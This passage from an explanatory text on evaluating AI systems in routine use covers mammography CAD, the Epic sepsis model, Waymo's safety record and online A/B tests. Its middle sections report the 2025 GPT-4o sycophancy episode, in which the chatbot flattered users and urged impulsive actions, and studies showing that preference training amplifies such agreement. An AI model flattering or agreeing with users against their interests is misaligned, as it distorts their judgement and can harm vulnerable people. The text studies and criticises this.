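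Later screening rounds could reveal much more about overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round, so 65 more women in the AI group had a diagnosis. Random assignment probably gave the two groups similar numbers of tumours at the start. If AI simply found these 65 cancers early, and both groups have the same kind of screening from then on, the standard group should eventually catch up. Any gap that remained after many years would be an estimate of how many women AI-supported screening had overdiagnosed.

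## Studies of systems in routine use

Hospitals and companies often adopt a system without first running a trial like MASAI. Researchers can study its results in everyday use, without choosing who uses it. These observational studies can cover far more cases than most trials and can reveal rare harms, changes in performance over time (drift), and workarounds, such as staff silencing alerts that go off too often. Their main weakness is confounding, which occurs when people who use a system differ from people who don't in some way that also affects the results.

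### Older mammography software

Long before MASAI, American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to judge. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the early studies that supported it were laboratory tests of how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms.

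In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) reports that Medicare paid about $7 per image and private insurers more than $20, while a second reading by a colleague earned nothing. Clinics could therefore profit from the software even if it found no more cancers.

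Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |

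Cancer detection did not rise with CAD. The most optimistic estimate before the study was that CAD would help radiologists find 20% more cancers, which would have raised detection from 4.1 to about 4.9 per 1,000. Radiologists did find more in situ cancers with CAD, so it would have looked successful in a study that counted only those.

Confounding could have distorted this comparison if better radiologists tended to work without CAD. Suppose that CAD has no effect, that skilled radiologists find 90% of cancers and that others find 80%. If skilled radiologists read 80% of the mammograms without CAD but only 20% of those with it, sensitivity will be 88% without CAD and 82% with it, and CAD will look harmful.

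Lehman and colleagues therefore separately analyzed 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes the effect of lasting differences in skill between radiologists. These radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference.

This result is less certain than the size of the whole study suggests. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among these as in the whole study, they included about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. If they had missed another 15, the difference would have disappeared. The radiologists also worked with and without CAD at different sites, which may have had different patients or equipment. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup.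 The study is strong evidence that CAD brought no large benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

### Why false prompts mattered

CAD made about three false marks per screening examination, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would mark one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 harmless areas. A radiologist who dismissed nearly every mark would easily dismiss the useful one too, but following up just 1% of the false marks would mean investigating 20 to 40 harmless areas for each additional cancer.

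Radiologists may also have paid less attention to areas that the software left unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible growths abnormal if CAD had not marked them.

Some early clinical studies could hardly have detected this problem, because the radiologist recorded a reading without CAD before looking at the software's marks and recording a second one. The radiologist had already searched the whole image, so the marks could help find more cancers but were unlikely to make the radiologist overlook any. In a busy clinic, a radiologist who expects help from the software may search less carefully from the start.

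Masud and colleagues describe a study of five radiologists and 267 cases in which reviewing the software's marks lengthened the average reading by 23 seconds, or 19%, and changed the radiologists' conclusions in only five cases.

Clinics kept using CAD anyway. In telephone surveys that Masud and colleagues cite, about 91% of American digital mammography practices used it in 2008 and 92% in 2016, the year after Lehman and colleagues published their results. Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

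### The Epic sepsis model

CAD gave radiologists too many prompts. Sepsis alerts can also be too frequent, and they can come too late. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

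Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments, reported that at the standard threshold the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

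The two AUROCs differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, with Epic using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes defined sepsis too imprecisely to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count scores that came after doctors suspected sepsis. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who develop sepsis, the model gives 20 a high score before any doctor is worried. Doctors then order antibiotics for another 40, which raises those patients' scores to the alert level a few hours before they meet the formal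 criteria for sepsis. If researchers count every score before patients meet the criteria, the model has identified 60% of cases, but only 20 of its 60 alerts gave doctors new information. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They calculated the AUROC twice. The first calculation used all scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The second used only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, because any of these orders suggests that the doctors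 already suspected sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors' first orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alerts that were right, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC fell only slightly when doctors' orders marked the cut-off, so the new model is not mainly detecting what doctors already suspected. It also did better than the first version at all four systems. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and the new results are not evidence in its favour.

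The sensitivity of 60% was calculated without some of the most urgent patients. Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, on Epic's advice that the model's early scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model identified about 42% of cases.

Doctors' reactions to the alerts may also have affected the results. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. If an alert led a doctor to order these for a patient whose organ damage had another cause, the alert would count as correct. A useful alert would count as false if it led to treatment that prevented organ damage. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that neither effect was large,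 though they could have cancelled out.

### One AUROC per patient, another per alert

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the same scores from the second version can look excellent or mediocre. Their study covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, during which the model ran but staff did not see its scores.

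The researchers first evaluated the model using one score per patient, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. But patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to give a false alarm.

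Tuttle and colleagues then judged the predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly analysis is closer to what nurses and doctors would experience, since they have to respond to each alert as it comes.

Many hospitals deal with frequent alerts by muting them for a while after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A false alarm in the morning can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis in the afternoon.

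These results may be too pessimistic for hospitals that tune the model, because Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned it, and the AUROC for individual predictions was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Neither study compared its patients with similar patients whose doctors worked without alerts, so neither can show whether the model saves lives.

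### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers more directly, because both use the same streets and crash injuries matter in themselves. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the crash record of its cars in five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their number of crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

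| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The counts include these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Serious crashes are so rare that only observation on this scale could reveal a difference. Human drivers would be expected to have about 0.2 serious crashes in a test of one million miles.

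Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers' injury crash rate is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.0 in Phoenix.

Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures are based on the number of its cars that crash, so the benchmark is based on the number of human-driven vehicles that crash. Counting each crash only once in the benchmark would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

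An estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact to the government. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles.

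The comparison may still be confounded, because the benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. The benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests if a robotaxi replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car, and larger if it replaces a drunk driver. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. In 2026 it restricted driving in some weather after finding that its cars might enter flooded roads, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The benchmark still includes human drivers' crashes in such weather.

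But to explain the whole difference in injury crashes, these factors would have to make the human rate 5.6 times too high. That is very unlikely because the comparison matches place and road type. The advantage also held when Waymo expanded to Atlanta, where its cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver where they operate.

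### School buses that the cars should not have passed

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation because of a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had occurred.

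Waymo traced the behaviour to a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were designed to avoid holding up buses. The update, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

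The incidents continued, and by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 with cameras on its buses, Education Week (2026) reported. None of these would appear in Waymo's crash figures, because the cars didn't hit anything. Crash figures also omit harms such as delays. In December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

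One incident in Austin had a different cause from the software fault. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

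Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Waymo said in December that its correction had made its cars better than humans at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's recall report mentions data on human violations but gives no figures. To check the claim, researchers would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it.

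The school bus violations do not outweigh the reduction in injury crashes. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed 200 school buses, each pass would need about a 43% chance of injuring a child to offset the 86 pedestrian injury crashes the cars avoided. The real chance must be far lower, since none of the known passes led to a collision.

A good crash record doesn't excuse the violations either. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis needs to know how they compare with human drivers overall, but a regulator also has to remove avoidable dangers from vehicles that are already safer than average. One faulty update can affect Waymo's whole fleet, just as an error in a single bail model can affect every decision made with it, but Waymo can also correct every car at once.

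In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

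Both statements could be true even if the correction greatly reduced the problem. The faulty update was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished correcting it. Almost a year then passed before the new inquiry. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen by roughly three-quarters. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real change.

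## Online experiments on users

Confounding can distort studies of routine use, but online companies can avoid it by randomly assigning each user a version of a product. In the simplest experiment, an A/B test, the company gives some users the current version (A) and others a changed one (B). It compares the two groups on a chosen outcome measure and usually releases the version that does better.

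An online experiment normally compares a new version with an older one, not with a human. But the outcome measure still decides which option wins, as it does in a comparison with doctors.

A/B tests often save companies from bad ideas. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Companies now run so many tests that one badly chosen measure can affect thousands of decisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 26 industry and university experts, says that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Most experiments last two weeks or less.

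### A bug that raised revenue

In one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft wanted to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue from them, so the bug looked like a success on these measures.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who couldn't find an answer searched again, and that they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad. To tell this apart from real success, they split the number of queries into three parts:

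queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't decide an A/B test, because the company sets the size of each group. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, although fewer may mean that they have given up. More sessions per user is a better sign, because satisfied people come back. These invented figures illustrate how the split exposes the bug:

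| | Normal results | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22.5 |

Queries rise by 12.5% even though people use the search engine 10% less often.

The loss of sessions may take time to appear. Sigerson and colleagues describe another experiment in which Bing deliberately gave users less relevant results. The users worked harder to finish the same tasks, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Kohavi and colleagues found that three months after a different bug, the affected users' activity had not fully recovered.

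Even counting clicks or queries accurately can be hard. In another test, new code slowed Bing slightly, yet users seemed to click more. The delay had given browsers more time to report each click, so fewer clicks went unrecorded.

A large rise in revenue can also be genuine. Kohavi's later book of the same title, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States. The gain held up in repeated tests, and the layout did not significantly hurt the main measures of user experience. The book's first chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains that Bing weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user because revenue alone could favour covering the site with ads.

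### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Companies can also ask users whether they like a product. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the new version fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

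OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B tests on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

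OpenAI also ran safety tests, but these mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH beat the other candidates in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and praising users.

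The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In either case, OpenAI had good results from users and a few experts' impressions to the contrary, and it gave more weight to the user results.

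OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

Part of the cause was probably a new reward signal that OpenAI had based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. OpenAI had also made other changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it judged the model by the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

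The A/B test may have been right about what most people liked, since the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and many others may have enjoyed the flattery. More seriously, a version that most people like may badly harm a few of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases alone don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of them, but the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

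An ordinary A/B test could easily miss harm this rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised the rate to 0.08%, 80,000 more people worldwide would show these signs. But a test with 100,000 users in each group would find about 80 cases against 70, a difference that chance alone often produces.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try updates early.

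OpenAI's commercial incentives did not change. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This is often true, but a count of returning users doesn't separate the people ChatGPT helps from those who have become dependent on it.

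### Approval without better judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can prefer a chatbot that makes their judgement worse. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

| Participants' answers afterwards | Sycophantic version compared with the other |
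|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

The sycophantic version would have won an A/B test that counted only the first two answers. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people and imaginary conflicts, gave similar results.

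However, the comparison included no neutral model. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from excessive criticism. This matters most for the real conflicts, because some participants may have been in the right. In the imaginary conflicts, a large online community had already judged that the person was in the wrong, so the sycophantic answers did lead participants away from the common view.

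Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A model could therefore beat human advisers on user approval partly by telling people what they want to hear.

### When training amplifies agreement

Many developers train chatbots on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this training increases sycophancy.

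In a simplified version of their model, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief gets a reward d points higher than every answer that corrects it. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

where β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If the chatbot first agrees 30% of the time and βd is 1, it will agree 54% of the time after training. If βd is 2, the figure is 76%. A chatbot that at first agrees only 1% of the time would rise to just 7%, so a model that reliably corrects users before this training has some protection.

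If a few flattering answers get extremely high rewards, strong training can increase sycophancy even though corrections get higher rewards on average, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

People's preference for agreement may be weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

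The results also depended on whom the researchers asked and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website for comparing chatbots favoured agreement by 23 percentage points. Participants from five countries in a project on diverse values slightly favoured disagreement. User approval therefore does not always favour sycophancy, but training can amplify even a small preference for agreement.

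A model can still learn to agree inappropriately when an AI model judges its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model did so about 3 percentage points more often when trained with a judge that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than with one that de-emphasised them.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement means what users do with a product, such as clicking, replying or spending time on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking posts by predicted engagement gave Twitter users what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random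 order.

The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
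| Readers' view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. By that measure it was a success, but users barely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less. The study doesn't establish lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

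Users' stated preferences are an imperfect measure too. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by these preferences, anger and hostility fell, mainly because users saw fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply of polite political tweets might get better results.

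Engagement is still useful for ranking content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back. It also finds that adding measures of quality, or asking users what they want to see, can increase this effect.

### Slow measures and holdout groups

Companies could reduce these problems by measuring results over months or years, but the answers might still be unclear. Running an experiment for longer usually makes its estimates more precise, but Kohavi and colleagues found that this hardly happens for sessions per user, because the variation between users grows too quickly. To halve the uncertainty, a company would need about four times as many users in the experiment each day.

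Short tests also lead to the same decision as longer ones most of the time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in 95% of which the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Most experts at their workshop thought that effects rarely change direction. But this kind of evidence relies on the measures a company already uses, so it can't show whether those measures leave something out. Companies also tend to stop clearly bad experiments early, so few of these have long-term results.

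Changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions the experts identified:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

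*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains mathematically how a change can increase retention in a test but eventually leave a service with fewer users. Suppose a service gains 100 casual and 100 devoted users each month. It keeps 50% of casual users and 90% of devoted ones from one month to the next, so their numbers settle at 200 and 1,000. A change then raises casual retention to 65% and lowers devoted retention to 88%. In the first month, the service keeps 30 more casual users and loses 20 more devoted ones, so the change looks beneficial in a test. But the numbers eventually settle at about 286 and 833, a total of 1,119 instead of 1,200. The total stays above 1,200 for the first four months, so a two-week test would miss the loss.

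A holdout group can reveal such losses without delaying a release. The company gives the new version to most users but keeps a small random group on the old one for months or years. If the new version does worse in the long run, the company can withdraw it. It can also use the results to check which early measures predict lasting effects.

Sigerson and colleagues consider at least some long experiments worth running but, as with surrogate endpoints in medicine, past results only help predict the effects of similar changes. For example, people who return after a week may also tend to be active two months later. If a company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can increase the number who return after a week without changing the number active two months later.

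Holdouts are expensive to maintain, deny some users improvements that work, and are hard to interpret if the company keeps changing the new version. *SQR* (2018), a paper on running online experiments, warns that companies often end holdouts without learning anything and recommends them only when there is a clear question to answer.

Some harms also reach the holdout group. If an engagement algorithm encourages people to write angrier posts, users without the algorithm will see those posts too, and the comparison will understate the harm. The comparison can also be misleading if it uses the wrong outcome measure. If a sycophantic chatbot made people more dependent on it every month, a comparison of daily visits would show a growing advantage for the chatbot.

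## Choosing outcome measures before a test

Running an experiment for longer does not correct a bad outcome measure, so researchers have to choose good measures before they start. Registering the measures in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. Researchers can find what a single measure leaves out by measuring harms separately, weighting errors by type and testing what the model actually predicts. Most of these steps have a drawback, often a larger or slower test.

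### Registration and outcome switching

Researchers register a trial by entering its outcome measures in a dated public database, usually for free and ideally before they enrol anyone. Readers can then check whether the published report uses the same measures. Registration reveals a change only if someone makes that check.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked reported outcomes against registered ones for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They found unexplained differences in 58 trials. Many of the differences involved secondary outcomes, but 13 trial reports omitted a registered primary outcome. On average, each report included 5.4 new outcomes that were not identified as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

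A registered outcome also has to be precise. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed a trial that compared two blood-transfusion policies and used further bleeding as its main clinical outcome. They varied three details: whether bleeding that had never stopped counted, whether doctors had to see the bleeding directly, and whether the count ended at discharge or after 28 days. The eight definitions gave odds ratios from 0.23, a very large effect, to 0.94, almost none. Five were statistically significant. If the trial's researchers had registered only "further bleeding", they could have reported any of the eight results without visibly switching outcomes.

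Researchers have at least as much choice in how they define "correct diagnosis." A model may give one answer or a list of five, and the graders may or may not accept a diagnosis that is close but not exact. Kahan and Jairath suggest that researchers publish in advance the code they will use to calculate the outcome.

### Several primary outcomes

Researchers who care about more than one result can name several primary outcomes. The statistical correction they need depends on whether success on one outcome is enough. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. If either result would count as success, the trial has two chances of a false positive, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

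Holm's method gives the same overall protection as the Bonferroni correction but rejects more null hypotheses. It arranges the p-values from smallest to largest, relaxes the threshold at each step and stops at the first failure. With three outcomes and an overall standard of 5%, the results might be:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
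| 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

One outcome passes under Bonferroni and all three pass under Holm. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that Spotify uses Bonferroni anyway because Bonferroni confidence intervals are easier for staff to understand. Many researchers make no correction. According to *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials*, only 7 of 29 trials that clearly stated several primary outcomes corrected for them.

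Other treatments have to succeed on every primary outcome. The FDA's example is a migraine drug that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring both successes does not add chances of a false positive, but it makes a real benefit easier to miss. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent outcomes, its power for both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The FDA does not let researchers compensate by relaxing the 5% standard to 6% or 7%, so they need more patients.

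Combining outcomes into a composite avoids both problems, but it can hide harm. In a kidney trial that the FDA describes, 52% of the first events were a doubling of a blood marker of kidney damage, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. Suppose a treatment prevented a third of the doublings but increased deaths by a quarter. For every 100 events, it would prevent about 17 doublings and cause about 7 more deaths, so the composite would improve by about 10%. The FDA therefore asks researchers to report each component separately.

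### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric can block a change but cannot by itself justify one. Spotify might test a feature that is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music, with podcast listening as the guardrail. Under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, the company releases a change only if all of these hold:

- At least one success metric has improved.
- Every guardrail metric is non-inferior.
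- No metric, including others such as app crashes, has become significantly worse.
- The experiment passes checks on its own quality, such as whether the two groups are the intended size.

The second condition is much stricter than the third in a small test. In the earlier example with 300 cases on each side, the model's 9 grave errors were not significantly more than the doctors' 3, so the model would have passed a rule that blocked only significant harm. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 percentage points fewer grave errors to 4.2 points more. If the hospital had set a margin of one point, the model would have failed.

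Guardrails can also block good changes. With ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless change would pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by raising the power of every test. To keep 80% power overall with one success metric and ten guardrails, each test needs about 98% power, which takes more than twice as many users. A hospital can't easily double its number of patients, so it may have to limit its guardrails to a few serious harms.

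Some harms are too rare for a guardrail of this kind to detect. The FDA still considers it unreasonable not to collect data on deaths and other grave events, even when a trial will have too few for a firm conclusion. Researchers can later combine the counts from several trials.

### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

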